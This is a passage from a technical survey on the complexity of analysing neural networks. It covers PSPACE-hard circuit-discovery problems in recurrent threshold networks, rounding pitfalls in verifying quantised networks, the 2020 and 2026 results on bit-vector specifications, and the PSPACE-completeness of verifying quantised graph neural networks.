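Each clause has a neuron that reads the counter. For x ∨ ¬y ∨ z, it fires if x − y + z ≥ 0, which fails only when x and z are 0 and y is 1. A chain of neurons then combines the clauses one at a time, with more copying neurons to keep the results in step. A single neuron for all m clauses would need m incoming connections and a threshold of m. The last neuron of the chain, M, fires m + 1 ticks after the counter has shown a satisfying assignment. The chain processes several assignments at once, so a new result arrives at every tick.

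The rest of the network handles the quantifiers. For ∃x₃∀x₂∃x₁, it consists of seven neurons, some delay chains and the output neuron. The letters replace the longer names used in the paper.

| Neuron | Fires at the next tick if | As a threshold condition |
|---|---|---|
| Z | M is on and x₂ = 0 | M − x₂ ≥ 1 |
| U | M is on and x₂ = 1 | M + x₂ ≥ 2 |
| A | Z or B is on, and P and Q are off | Z + B − 2P − 2Q ≥ 1 |
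| B | Z or A is on, and P and Q are off | Z + A − 2P − 2Q ≥ 1 |
| P | x₃ has just changed from 0 to 1 | new x₃ − old x₃ ≥ 1 |
| Q | x₃ has just changed from 1 to 0 | old x₃ − new x₃ ≥ 1 |
| S | A and U are on | A + U ≥ 2 |

Here x₂ and x₃ are delayed copies of the counter's bits. By the time M outputs its result for an assignment, the counter has advanced, so the network has to compare that result with the earlier bits.

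A and B are the memory. If the matrix is true at some point while x₂ = 0, Z switches both on, and from then on each keeps the other on. If the matrix is also true at some point while x₂ = 1, U fires, and S fires because A and B are still on. The count always reaches x₂ = 0 before x₂ = 1, so the network only has to store the result for x₂ = 0.

P and Q reset the memory whenever x₃ changes, because a success with one value of x₃ must not count towards the other. Their weight is −2 because Z and B can be on together. A weight of −1 would then leave a sum of 1, which is enough to keep A on.

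The network needs no memory for the ∃ variables, because a success at any time satisfies "there exists". While x₂ has one value, x₁ takes both of its values in turn, and a success with either makes Z or U fire. Similarly, the output neuron copies S, so it fires at some time if at least one value of x₃ works.

### Two formulas, step by step

The formula ∃x₃∀x₂∃x₁ (x₃ ∧ (x₁ ≠ x₂)) is true, because the ∃ player can set x₃ = 1 and then set x₁ to the opposite of x₂. The formula ∃x₃∀x₂∃x₁ (x₁ ∧ (x₂ = x₃)) is false, because the ∀ player can make x₂ differ from either choice of x₃. The table leaves out the delays.

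| Count | x₃x₂x₁ | x₃ ∧ (x₁ ≠ x₂) | What happens | x₁ ∧ (x₂ = x₃) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 0 | | 0 | |
| 1 | 001 | 0 | | 1 | memory goes on |
| 2 | 010 | 0 | | 0 | |
| 3 | 011 | 0 | | 0 | |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | reset | 0 | reset, memory goes off |
| 5 | 101 | 1 | memory goes on | 0 | |
| 6 | 110 | 1 | S fires, then the output | 0 | |
| 7 | 111 | 0 | | 1 | U fires, but the memory is off |

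The first matrix is true at count 5, where x₂ = 0, and at count 6, where x₂ = 1. Because x₃ is 1 at both counts, the memory from 5 is still on when the signal for 6 arrives. The counter shows 5 at tick 11 and 6 at tick 12. The matrix has three clauses in CNF, so M fires at ticks 15 and 16. The memory is on from tick 17, when U fires for the count of 6. S fires at tick 18 and the output fires at tick 19.

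The second matrix succeeds at 1 and at 7, so it also has one success with x₂ = 0 and one with x₂ = 1. But the success at 1 has x₃ = 0, and the success at 7 has x₃ = 1. Without the reset at 4, the memory would still be on at 7 and the output would fire at tick 20, even though the formula is false.

The network also needs Q because the counter starts again after 7. The matrix x₁ ∧ (x₂ ≠ x₃) is true at 3 and 5, and the formula is again false. In the first round, the memory is off at 3 and turns on at 5. If the change of x₃ from 1 back to 0 did not clear the memory, it would still be on at 3 in the second round, and the output would fire.

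### More variables

With five variables, ∃x₅∀x₄∃x₃∀x₂∃x₁, the network contains two copies of the same seven neurons. The first set handles x₂, and every change of x₃, once in four counts, clears its memory. The second set handles x₄ and takes S from the first set in place of M. Every change of x₅, once in 16 counts, clears its memory. From count 0 to count 7, x₅ and x₄ are both 0. If ∀x₂∃x₁ φ is true for x₃ = 0, the first S fires between counts 0 and 3, and if it is true for x₃ = 1, the first S fires between counts 4 and 7. Either way, the memory for x₄ turns on. The network then tests x₄ = 1 during counts 8 to 15.

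The proof for all n is by induction over these layers, but its main lemma is slightly wrong as printed. For odd i, the lemma requires a layer's S neuron to fire at every count for which the remaining formula is true with the current values of xᵢ to xₙ. In the first example, ∀x₂∃x₁ φ is true for x₃ = 1, so S would have to fire at all counts from 4 to 7, but it fires only at 6. In fact, S fires at least once in each stretch of counts during which xᵢ to xₙ stay the same and the remaining formula is true. The next layer needs only one firing per stretch, so the induction still works and the theorem holds.

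### How small the parts are

Each neuron in the network has at most six connections, incoming and outgoing combined, and no weight or threshold exceeds 2 in absolute value. Because each variable occurs at most four times, a bit of the counter needs no more than six connections, with one coming in, one to its delay chain and one for each clause that contains the variable.

These bounds mean that all of the complexity is in the wiring, whereas in the slow symmetric networks much of it is in the huge weights. The network is also fairly small. The examples with three variables and three clauses need 49 neurons, most of which only delay signals. For 101 variables and 130 clauses, the construction gives about 38,000 neurons, and one round of the counter takes 2¹⁰¹ ticks.

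### Which neurons are enough, and which are indispensable

Sharma and Srivastava's interest was in neuroscience. Experimenters can now silence chosen neurons in a living animal and see whether a behaviour survives. In fruit flies, for instance, suppressing a single pair of neurons abolishes certain feeding behaviours. Ramaswamy (2019), in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, turned the aims of such experiments into formal problems with these definitions:

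- A degenerate circuit is a set of neurons that still produces the behaviour when all the others are silenced. The name comes from biology, where "degeneracy" means that different parts of a system can do the same job. One of Ramaswamy's examples is a simple motor task that animals can perform without the motor cortex.
- A minimal degenerate circuit has no smaller degenerate circuit inside it. A minimum one has the fewest neurons of all.
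- A vital set shares at least one neuron with every degenerate circuit. If a single neuron is a vital set, it belongs to every degenerate circuit and is indispensable.

Ramaswamy listed six tasks and proved each NP-hard. Sharma and Srivastava strengthened this to PSPACE-hardness for four: finding a degenerate circuit of a given size, a minimal degenerate circuit of a given size, a minimum degenerate circuit, and all indispensable neurons. Their results do not cover the other two, which are finding a minimal vital set of a given size and counting such sets.

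The behaviour considered is the firing of the output neuron. A set of neurons counts as degenerate if it includes the input and output neurons and its output neuron fires exactly when the full network's does. In the network built from a quantified formula, the output neuron only copies the last S neuron.

If the formula is true, the output neuron fires, and no set without that S neuron can make it fire. Every degenerate circuit therefore has at least three neurons, and the S neuron is indispensable. If the formula is false, the output neuron never fires. The input and output neurons alone reproduce this behaviour, so they form a degenerate circuit of size two, and no other neuron is indispensable. Anyone who can find a minimum or minimal degenerate circuit, or list the indispensable neurons, can therefore tell whether the formula is true.

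Approximating the smallest degenerate circuit is just as hard as finding it. Suppose a polynomial-time method always finds a degenerate circuit with at most c·log N times as many neurons as the smallest, where N is the size of the network, c is a constant and the logarithm is to base 2. If it returns more than 2c·log N neurons for the network built from the formula, the smallest degenerate circuit has more than two neurons and the formula is true. Otherwise, the returned circuit has at most N²ᶜ firing patterns, few enough to simulate in polynomial time. With N = 1,024 and c = 1, for example, it has at most 20 neurons and about a million patterns. Its output fires exactly when the full network's does, so simulating it shows whether the formula is true. The method would therefore solve TQBF in polynomial time.

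All these problems are also in PSPACE, since a program can try every set of neurons in turn and simulate each in the same memory. Simulating a single run of a recurrent network is already PSPACE-hard, and searching over sets does not raise the complexity class, whereas the results on circuit discovery show that in feedforward networks searching for a circuit is harder than running one.

### What an experimenter already knows

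These proofs depend on not knowing whether the output ever fires. Ramaswamy starts from an animal that is performing the behaviour, so the output is known to fire. One can then look for a degenerate circuit of at most five neurons in polynomial time, by trying every set of up to five neurons and running each for 2⁵ + 1 = 33 ticks. The PSPACE-hardness for circuits of size two disappears, because it came only from the difficulty of deciding whether the full network's output fires.

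Deciding whether silencing one given neuron would stop a behaviour is PSPACE-hard even if the behaviour is known to occur. A small change to the construction shows this. A new neuron copies the input neuron, and the output fires if either this neuron or the last S neuron was on. The output now always fires at tick 2, but with the new neuron silenced, it fires only if the formula is true.

This differs slightly from asking whether the neuron is indispensable in Ramaswamy's sense. In the example with the matrix x₁ ∧ (x₂ = x₃), silencing the new neuron stops the output from firing. But if one also silences P, nothing resets the memory at 4 and the output fires at tick 20. The new neuron is therefore not indispensable, because there is a degenerate circuit without it. Networks with negative weights often behave this way, which limits what one can conclude from silencing neurons one at a time.

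Ramaswamy also concludes that, unless P = NP, no general method can always manage with fewer than exponentially many experiments. This goes further than NP-hardness allows. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method exists, but there could still be one that takes more than polynomial and less than exponential time. The bound from NP-hardness also applies to the total work, including the computation between experiments, so it doesn't limit the number of experiments by itself. Given a full description of the network and unlimited computing time, one would need no experiments.

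His other argument doesn't depend on complexity theory. Most of the animals he considers have more neurons than there are seconds in their lives. At one experiment a second, testing each neuron just once would take longer than the animal's lifetime. A polynomial-time method could still be far too slow, so the practical limit is much tighter than the theoretical one.

### A limit on the number of ticks

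The theorem depends on loops, which let a small network run for exponentially many ticks. In a feedforward network of d layers, a pulse from the input passes through in d ticks. A feedforward network applied repeatedly to its own output is also recurrent, so the loop can be outside the network.

The problem of whether the output fires within T ticks is in P if T is at most polynomial in the size of the network, because one can run the network for T ticks. One can also unroll the network into a feedforward one by copying every neuron for each tick, a construction that Šíma traces to Savage in 1972. The 49-neuron example, run until its output fires at tick 19, becomes a feedforward network with 19 layers and 931 neurons. Unrolling a full round of the 101-variable network would take 2¹⁰¹ layers.

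With such a limit, deciding whether some set of at most k neurons makes the output fire within T ticks is again in NP, with the set as the certificate. Deciding whether a given neuron belongs to every such set is again in coNP. The time-limited model is probably the better one for most of the behaviours in these experiments. If a tick lasts a millisecond, a fly that responds to a taste within a second has used at most 1,000 ticks. Ramaswamy's NP-hardness result is then more relevant to the experiment than PSPACE-hardness is.

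The limit T has to be small in value, not just short when written out. If T is part of the instance and written in binary, a limit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ takes only 1,001 digits. T can then be large enough for the simulation to cover every pattern of the network, which makes the problem PSPACE-complete again.

PSPACE is still an upper bound without a time limit only because each neuron stores a single bit. If neurons can hold any fraction between 0 and 1, one neuron can store a string of any length in its digits, so the network's memory is unbounded. Šíma reports that for such networks with rational weights and only 25 neurons, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the computation ends.

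## Quantised networks: the 2020 reduction from TQBF and its 2026 clarification

The recurrent network that Sharma and Srivastava built from a formula tests one assignment per tick. A feedforward network whose numbers have very many bits can test all of them in one pass, because each bit of a number can stand for a different assignment. In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2020), Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić used this idea to prove that verifying a quantised network can be PSPACE-hard. In May 2026 Alsmann and colleagues disputed their explanation of the extra hardness.

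### Why a proof about real numbers is not enough

Suppose two neurons each compute x/2 and a third adds the results. Over the real numbers, it is easy to prove that the output always equals the input. If the network instead computes with whole numbers and rounds down, this fails for every odd input. For x = 3, each of the first two neurons gives 1, so the output is 2.

Floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, have the same problem on a smaller scale. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, where 2²⁴ + 1 has no exact representation. The order of operations can also change the result. In 64-bit arithmetic with rounding down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 is 1. A proof about the exact network therefore may not hold for the network in use,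 where the order of additions can depend on the hardware.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for inputs that refute the robustness claims of a verifier, and found some for a trained network. That verifier was complete, meaning that it never underestimates how robust a network is, so it had no safety margin to absorb rounding errors. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a more cautious method, which overestimates how quickly the outputs can change. This method also issued false certificates, but for ordinary trained networks only at tiny distances:

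| Number format | Distances at which the search found false certificates |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | about 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| 32-bit | about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 64-bit | about 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The search refuted no certificate for a test image at the distances people normally test (between 0.141 and 0.3 for these three image classifiers). Murray then added a bias of a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of one classifier and cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but it magnified the rounding errors about a millionfold, and the search refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates. So a real-number proof may be good enough for a 32-bit network, but only if the network's rounding errors are small. Rounding errors are usually not small in networks that use four to eight bits. Henzinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same network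 met or violated its specification depending on the number of bits.

### What a quantised neuron computes

In the 2020 model each neuron takes three steps:

1. It adds up its weighted inputs and a bias.
2. It divides the sum by 2ˢ and rounds down.
3. It replaces a negative result by 0 and a result above 2ᴺ − 1 by 2ᴺ − 1.

For example, if the sum is 300 and s = 2, the second step gives 75. The largest possible output with N = 6 is 63, so the neuron outputs 63.

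Dividing a binary number by 4 and rounding down deletes its last two bits, so 300 (100101100) becomes 75 (1001011). In a string of fixed width, the remaining bits move two places to the right and zeros fill the gap, so 1011 becomes 0010. Programmers call this a shift, and the reduction uses rounding only to perform it.

A specification in the 2020 problem can apply "and", "or" and "not" to strings position by position (for instance, 0011 ∧ 0101 = 0001) and can require two strings to be equal. The theorem is that the verification problem for quantised networks with such specifications is PSPACE-hard, even without any condition on the inputs.

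On their own, these specifications are no harder than SAT. *More on the Complexity of Quantifier-Free Fixed-Size Bit-Vector Logics with Binary Encoding* (Fröhlich, Kovásznai and Biere, 2013) gives the reason. Bitwise operations act on each bit position separately, so a true equation stays true when positions are removed, and a false one stays false as long as one position where its two sides differ is kept. Once any constants other than 0 have been removed, a formula of length 100 therefore never needs more than 100 positions, even if its strings are a million bits wide.

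### One bit for every setting of the ∀ variables

A quantified formula with k ∀ variables has 2ᵏ possible settings of those variables, so the reduction makes every number in the network 2ᵏ bits wide, with one bit for each setting. Each ∀ variable becomes a fixed string listing its value in every setting. Each ∃ variable becomes a string listing the ∃ player's reply in every setting, which is the truth table of the player's strategy for that variable. The network receives these truth tables as its input.

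For ∀x∃y (x ≠ y) there is one ∀ variable, so two bits are enough:

| | Setting x = 0 | Setting x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 |
| y | 1 | 0 |
| x ≠ y | 1 | 1 |

The string for x is 01. The input can supply 10 for y, and comparing the two strings bit by bit gives 11. Every bit is 1, so the matrix is true in every setting and the formula is true.

In ∃y∀x (x ≠ y), y has the same value in both settings of x, so its string can only be 00 or 11. Comparing it with 01 gives 01 or 10, never 11, so the formula is false.

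In the second formula, the network must copy bits to prevent y from being 10. If j of the k ∀ variables come before an ∃ variable, the ∃ variable's truth table needs only 2ʲ rows. The input supplies a block of 2ʲ bits, and the network repeats the block until it fills all 2ᵏ positions. In ∃y∀x, the block is a single bit, which the network copies into both positions.

With two ∀ variables, u and v, the prefix ∀u∃y∀v∃z gives these strings:

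| | u = 0, v = 0 | u = 1, v = 0 | u = 0, v = 1 | u = 1, v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| v | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| y | a | b | a | b |
| z | c | d | e | f |

The input can set a and b to any values, but the second half of y is a copy of the first, so y can depend on u but not on v. The matrix (y ≠ u) ∧ (z ≠ v) is true in every column if y is 1010 and z is 1100. The matrix y ≠ v can't be true in every column, because a would have to be 1 in the first column and 0 in the third.

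A single "there exists an input" replaces the alternating quantifiers because the input is long enough to contain a complete strategy, and the matrix check covers all the opponent's choices at once.

### How the network builds the strings

The fixed strings are 2ᵏ bits long, too long to write into the instance, so the network has to make them. It starts from a string of 2ᵏ ones. An input neuron supplies a candidate, and two further neurons shift it, one by a single place and the other so far that only the first bit is left. The specification requires the first bit to be 1. It also requires every 1 in the string shifted by one place to coincide with a 1 in the original, so each 1 forces the next bit to be 1 as well. Only the string of ones passes. (The logic has bitwise "not", so the specification could also have required the candidate to equal "not 0".)

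For a ∀ variable, the network shifts the string of ones by two different amounts and subtracts. With k = 2, the string for u takes four operations:

- Shift 1111 by one place: 0111.
- Shift 1111 by two places: 0011.
- Subtract the second result from the first: 0100. The first two bits are the block 01, and the rest are zeros.
- Shift 0100 by two places and add the result to 0100: 0101.

The last operation doubles the number of copies of the block. Repeating it with shifts of 4, 8, 16 and so on fills a string of any length 2ᵏ. The copies occupy different positions, so the additions never produce a carry. For v, the two shifts are by two and four places, and the subtraction gives 0011 immediately.

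Each ∃ variable has its own input neuron. The specification uses a shifted string of ones as a mask to require that all bits after the first block are 0. The doubling operation then copies the block. For y in the example, the input 1000 becomes 1000 + 0010 = 1010.

Two shift amounts in the printed appendix appear to be mistakes. For a ∀ variable that follows j other ∀ variables, the two shifts before the subtraction should be by 2ʲ and 2ʲ⁺¹ places. The appendix gives 2²ʲ for the second shift, which equals the first when j = 0 and makes the difference 0. The doubling operations also need shifts by powers of two, but the appendix gives only the exponents. With these corrections, the proof works as described.

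Finally, the specification evaluates the matrix φ at every position. It contains φ with a string in place of each variable and a bitwise operation in place of each connective, and it requires the result to be all ones. The network moves bits between positions, which the specification can't do, but it never evaluates φ.

### A width of 1,048,576 bits in 21 digits

For 20 ∀ variables, every number in the network has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 bits. In the instance, this width is written in binary as a 1 followed by 20 zeros, which takes 21 digits, and each shift amount takes at most as many. Each doubling takes about three neurons, so a formula with 20 ∀ and 20 ∃ variables needs fewer than 3,000 neurons. A polynomial-time program can write down this instance.

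Running the network requires storing the neurons' values in full. At a width of a million bits, each value takes up 128 kilobytes. For 100 ∀ variables, the width can be written in 101 binary digits, but a single value has about 10³⁰ bits, more than any computer could store.

At ordinary bit widths, the reduction can handle only a few ∀ variables, since eight bits are enough for three and 64 bits for six. If the instance had to contain one symbol for each bit of the width, the translation would take exponential time and would no longer be a polynomial-time reduction.

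This effect was already known for formulas without networks. In their talk on *On the Complexity of Fixed-Size Bit-Vector Logics with Binary Encoded Bit-Width*, Kovásznai, Fröhlich and Biere (2012) showed a few lines of text that encode the question of whether x + y can differ from y + x for million-bit numbers. A standard tool turned these lines into a one-gigabyte SAT instance, and at ten million bits it could not produce one. They proved that deciding bit-vector formulas with the usual operations is NP-complete if the widths are written in unary and NEXPTIME-complete if they are written in binary. Their proof already used the fixed strings 01010101, 00110011 and 00001111 for three ∀ variables.

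A year later the same three researchers found that, with widths in binary, the complexity depends on how far a formula can move bits:

| Operations allowed besides bitwise logic and equality | Complexity |
|---|---|
| No shifts | NP-complete |
| Shifts by one place | PSPACE-complete |
| Shifts by any constant, written in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |

The 2020 specifications belong in the first row. But a neuron rounds by shifting by a constant, and instances of the 2020 problem give this constant in binary. The network and the specification together can therefore do everything in the third row.

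In 2020, Henzinger and colleagues proved that the problem is PSPACE-hard and observed that it is in NEXPTIME, because a nondeterministic program can guess an input and run the network on it in exponential time. They left the exact complexity open. The older proof shows that the problem is NEXPTIME-hard, and therefore NEXPTIME-complete. It reduces from formulas in which each ∃ variable has its own list of the ∀ variables it may depend on. In ∀u∀v∃y(u)∃z(v), for example, y may depend only on u and z only on v, which no left-to-right order of quantifiers can express. Deciding whether such formulas are true is NEXPTIME-complete.

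A quantised network can encode them with one extra neuron for each forbidden dependence. For example, to make z independent of u, the neuron shifts z by one place, so that each setting where u = 1 lines up with the otherwise identical setting where u = 0. The specification then requires z and its shifted copy to agree wherever u is 1. With u = 0101, this leaves only strings of the form ccee for z. The verification problem, as the 2020 paper defines it, is therefore NEXPTIME-complete, which is harder than PSPACE-complete unless the two classes are equal.

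### The 2026 table

Alsmann and colleagues separate two cases that the 2020 theorem does not distinguish. In the first, the network is already quantised and the instance lists every bit of every weight, so a width of a million bits makes each weight a million symbols long. In the second, the weights are ordinary fractions, and the instance separately specifies the arithmetic in which to run the network, with the width written in binary. They motivate the first case with someone who verifies a network on the machine where it runs, which has registers of a fixed size, and the second with someone who downloads a network and may get a recommended width as a separate number.

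| Arithmetic | Linear specifications | Bit-vector specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fractions | NP-complete | not applicable |
| Already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Fixed point, width part of the input | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Floating point, width part of the input, constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Floating point in general | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

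In fixed-point arithmetic, all numbers have the same number of digits after the point. A floating-point number consists of a string of significant digits and an exponent, which gives the position of the point.

The results for networks that are already quantised have short proofs. The certificate is the input itself, which is no longer than the weights already in the instance. A program runs the network on this input and checks the linear or bitwise specification. Hardness follows from the gadgets for 3-SAT, which use only small whole numbers and ½ as weights and biases.

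For linear specifications with the width in binary, the input could be exponentially long, so the proof has to show that a short one is enough. It should be, because once a certificate has fixed which ReLUs are active, a rounding step such as "y is x/2 rounded down" becomes the conditions 2y ≤ x ≤ 2y + 1 on whole numbers. Lists of linear conditions on whole numbers have short solutions if they have any. Alsmann and colleagues argue instead from the corresponding fact about fractions, and they assume that rounding the weights to the given width takes polynomial time. But a weight of ⅓ can have exponentially many digits after this rounding, so the argument for these three entries is weaker than for the rest of the table.

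The PSPACE-hardness comes from the 2020 theorem, but its construction doesn't fit the 2026 definitions directly, because a weight is now a fraction and there is no separate shift amount. To shift a number by 2¹⁹ places, a neuron would have to multiply it by a fraction whose denominator has 524,289 binary digits. This change in how weights are written is also why the table can have PSPACE-complete entries although the 2020 version of the problem is NEXPTIME-complete.

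However, shifts by one place are enough for PSPACE-hardness, and a weight of ½ with rounding down provides them. The 2013 reduction from quantified formulas needs only these shifts. It reads each column of the fixed strings as a binary number and requires every column to be one more than its neighbour, as in 00, 01, 10, 11. An ∃ variable may change its value from one column to the next only if a ∀ variable before it in the formula also changes. The outermost variable changes most slowly, as in the counter of the recurrent network. The reduction carries over to fixed-point networks with some care about the sign bit, which is 0 in every ReLU output. In floating point, halving a number changes only its exponent, but if x is between 1 and 2, computing x/2 + 1 shifts the digits after the point one place to the right.

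### Checking a network one column at a time

Showing that the fixed-point problem is in PSPACE requires searching through inputs that are too long to store. Alsmann and colleagues do this with a finite automaton that reads all the inputs and outputs in parallel from right to left, one bit of each per step.

Schoolchildren check sums in this way. To check that 15 is 3 × 5, write 5 as 0101 and 15 as 1111 and start at the right:

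| Bit of 5 | Three times the bit, plus the carry | Bit of the result | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The carry never exceeds 2, however long the numbers are. For a whole network, the automaton's state contains a carry for every sum, the current position, and guesses made at the start about which ReLUs are active and which way each result rounds. At the last bit, the automaton checks the guesses against the signs and remainders and checks for overflow. For numbers of a million bits, the position takes about 20 bits to store, and the space needed for the rest of the state depends on the size of the network.

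The specification is even easier to check. For each equation between strings, the automaton needs one bit to record whether the two sides have agreed so far. At the end, it combines these bits according to the specification's "and"s, "or"s and "not"s.

The automaton has exponentially many states, but each has a short description, and a program can quickly check whether one state follows from another. Verification then amounts to checking whether the automaton accepts any string, which is a reachability problem in a succinctly described graph. Savitch's theorem allows the program to guess, so it only has to hold one guessed column of bits and one state at a time.

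The argument is convincing for weights such as 3 or ¾, which have few binary digits. For ⅓, Alsmann and colleagues show how to compute any single digit of the weight without computing the ones before it. The millionth binary digit after the point depends only on the remainder of 2⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹ divided by 3, which can be found quickly with modular arithmetic. But a digit of a product depends on many digits of both factors, and they do not explain why a small carry is still enough if the weight itself has a million digits. If the network multiplies an input x by exactly ⅓ and rounds only the result y, the automaton can check y by comparing 3y with x, again with small carries. If the network rounds the weight first, as the paper's definitions suggest, the proof needs another step.

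Floating-point addition raises a further difficulty because the points of the two numbers must first be lined up by shifting one number by the difference between the exponents. An automaton that reads one column at a time has to store all the bits in between. If the exponent's width is constant, so is the largest possible shift, and the bits fit into the automaton's state. Alsmann and colleagues consider a constant width realistic because formats often differ in precision but not in range, citing the 16-bit format bf16 and the ordinary 32-bit format. If the exponent's width is also part of the input, the shift can be exponentially long. For that case they have only the NEXPTIME bound, and they leave open whether the problem is that hard.

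### What causes the jump

Henzinger and colleagues argue that the specifications alone are in NP, so "the additional hardness really comes from the quantized neural networks". Alsmann and colleagues reply that the added hardness comes from the richer specification language and is "not due to quantisation", since verification with linear specifications is in NP.

Both arguments have the same form. Each removes one part of the problem, finds that the rest is in NP, and gives the missing part all the credit. This would be sound if only one part were necessary. The 2026 table shows that at least two are:

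| | Width written out in full | Width written in binary |
|---|---|---|
| Linear specifications | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Bit-vector specifications | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete for fixed point |

The jump to PSPACE-completeness appears when the specification can refer to individual bits and the instance can describe exponentially many of them in a few digits. Quantisation alone does not cause it, since no entry for linear specifications is PSPACE-complete. The specification language alone does not cause it either, since only one of the two entries in the second row is PSPACE-complete.

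The ability to describe non-convex sets doesn't explain the jump in complexity either. Alsmann and colleagues emphasise that bit-vector specifications have this ability, while a list of linear conditions doesn't. But the specification "the output is in region A or in region B", where the regions are separate, already describes a non-convex set, and the problem stays in NP because a certificate only has to add which region the output is in.

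PSPACE-hardness also depends on the network, because bitwise specifications without shifts are only NP-complete, even when the bit width is written in binary. Something has to carry information from one bit to another, and in the 2020 proof rounding does this. Addition would also work, since x + x moves every bit one place to the left, and Fröhlich and colleagues note that formulas with only bitwise operations, equality and addition are PSPACE-complete. So the hardness requires a network that does arithmetic on bits, but not the loss of precision that people usually associate with quantisation.

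Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that their specification language is more expressive than most users need. The usual specifications are combinations of linear inequalities, for which looking at single bits would be enough. They also suggest that the theorem helps explain why tools for quantised networks handle smaller networks than tools for real-valued ones. The 2026 results make this explanation doubtful. The Tesla hardware they mention as an example runs 8-bit networks, and at that fixed width verification is NP-complete with either kind of specification, as it is for real-valued networks.

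## Graph networks and iterated networks, 2025–2026

Verifying a quantised feedforward network is PSPACE-hard only if the instance gives the bit-width in binary and the specification refers to individual bits. Verifying a graph neural network is PSPACE-hard even with three-bit numbers and linear conditions, because the input graph can be exponentially larger than the network.

### Message passing

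A graph consists of nodes and arrows between them, and here each node also has a few numbers called features. In a social network, for example, the nodes are accounts, arrows lead from each account to its friends, and one feature is the number of messages the account sends per minute. A graph neural network updates these features in layers, through a process called message passing. In each layer, every node adds up its neighbours' current features, and a small feedforward network computes the node's new features from this sum and its old ones. After the last layer, the graph neural network gives an output for a chosen node.

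*Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard, 2025) uses a one-layer network for detecting bots. For an account that sends x messages a minute and whose friends send s in total, the network outputs x/125 and s/1000. For example, it outputs 0.8 and 1 for an account that sends 100 messages a minute and has four friends who send 250 each.

With two layers, the output also depends on friends of friends, and with L layers, on every node within L steps. If each node has at most five neighbours, the output of a ten-layer network can depend on 12,207,031 nodes. The network accepts graphs of any size and shape, so a guarantee has to hold for all of them, and trying every feature value on one graph would not be enough.

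An instance of the linear-constrained validity problem consists of a quantised graph network, linear conditions on the chosen node's features and on its output, and a limit, possibly infinite, on the number of neighbours per node. The problem is to decide whether, in every graph within the limit, the output of every node that meets the input conditions also meets the output conditions. In the example, every account that sends at least 100 messages gets a first output of at least 0.6. The guarantee fails if 0.6 is replaced with 0.9, because the account above is a counterexample.

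Sälzer and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete. The bit-width is in unary, so an instance with n-bit numbers has at least n symbols.

### Searching for a graph in little memory

The proof of membership first translates the network into a logical formula. The formula compares expressions with numbers, and an expression may contain features, sums, multiples, the activation function and agg(ξ), which is the sum of ξ over a node's neighbours. The example network becomes

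y₁ = ReLU(x/125) ∧ y₂ = agg(x)/1000

Adding x ≥ 100 and y₁ < 0.9 gives a formula that only counterexamples satisfy.

Each layer uses the previous layer's expressions twice, once for the node itself and once inside agg. Writing them out in full each time would double the formula's length with every layer, as happened in the first attempt at a formula for a machine's run. The translation avoids this by writing each expression once and referring back to it.

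The program then looks for a graph that satisfies the formula:

1. At the chosen node, guess a value for every expression and check that the values fit together.
2. Guess the number of neighbours and the values of their expressions, and check that they add up to the guessed sums.
3. Explore the first neighbour in the same way, erase the working, and go on to the next.

In a network of L layers, the search can stop after L levels. It stores only one branch of the tree and the guesses for the neighbours along it. With ten layers and five neighbours per node, that is at most 51 nodes from a tree of about 12 million. By Savitch's theorem, the guessing does not take the problem out of PSPACE. If the number of neighbours is unlimited, the program handles them one at a time and keeps running totals. Whenever all the totals return to earlier values, the neighbours in between can be dropped, so exponentially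 many neighbours are enough, and a counter of polynomial length can keep track of them.

If the number of layers is fixed and the limit on neighbours is written in unary, the relevant part of a counterexample has polynomial size and can serve as a certificate, so the validity problem is in coNP. PSPACE-hardness therefore depends on the number of layers growing with the instance, or on nodes with very many neighbours.

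### Quantifiers as layers of neighbours

The hardness proof reduces from TQBF via modal logic, whose formulas describe true/false labels on the nodes of a graph. The formula ◇φ is true at a node if φ is true at some neighbour, and □φ is true if φ is true at every neighbour. These operators resemble ∃ and ∀, but they range over neighbours instead of truth values. The reduction therefore has to give every node one neighbour for each value of the next variable.

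For ∀x∃y (x ≠ y), four conditions at the starting node do this:

- ◇x ∧ ◇¬x. One neighbour has x true and another has x false.
- □(◇y ∧ ◇¬y). Each of these has a neighbour with y true and one with y false.
- □((x → □x) ∧ (¬x → □¬x)). The value of x stays the same from the first level to the second.
- □◇(x ≠ y). Whichever neighbour the ∀ player picks, the ∃ player can move on to a node where x ≠ y.

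A tree of seven nodes satisfies all four conditions. For ∃y∀x (x ≠ y), the variables swap places and the last condition becomes ◇□(x ≠ y). No graph satisfies this version, because each value of y leads to a node where x equals y. A formula with n variables gives a tree with n levels below the starting node and 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 nodes in total, but the conditions have only polynomial length.

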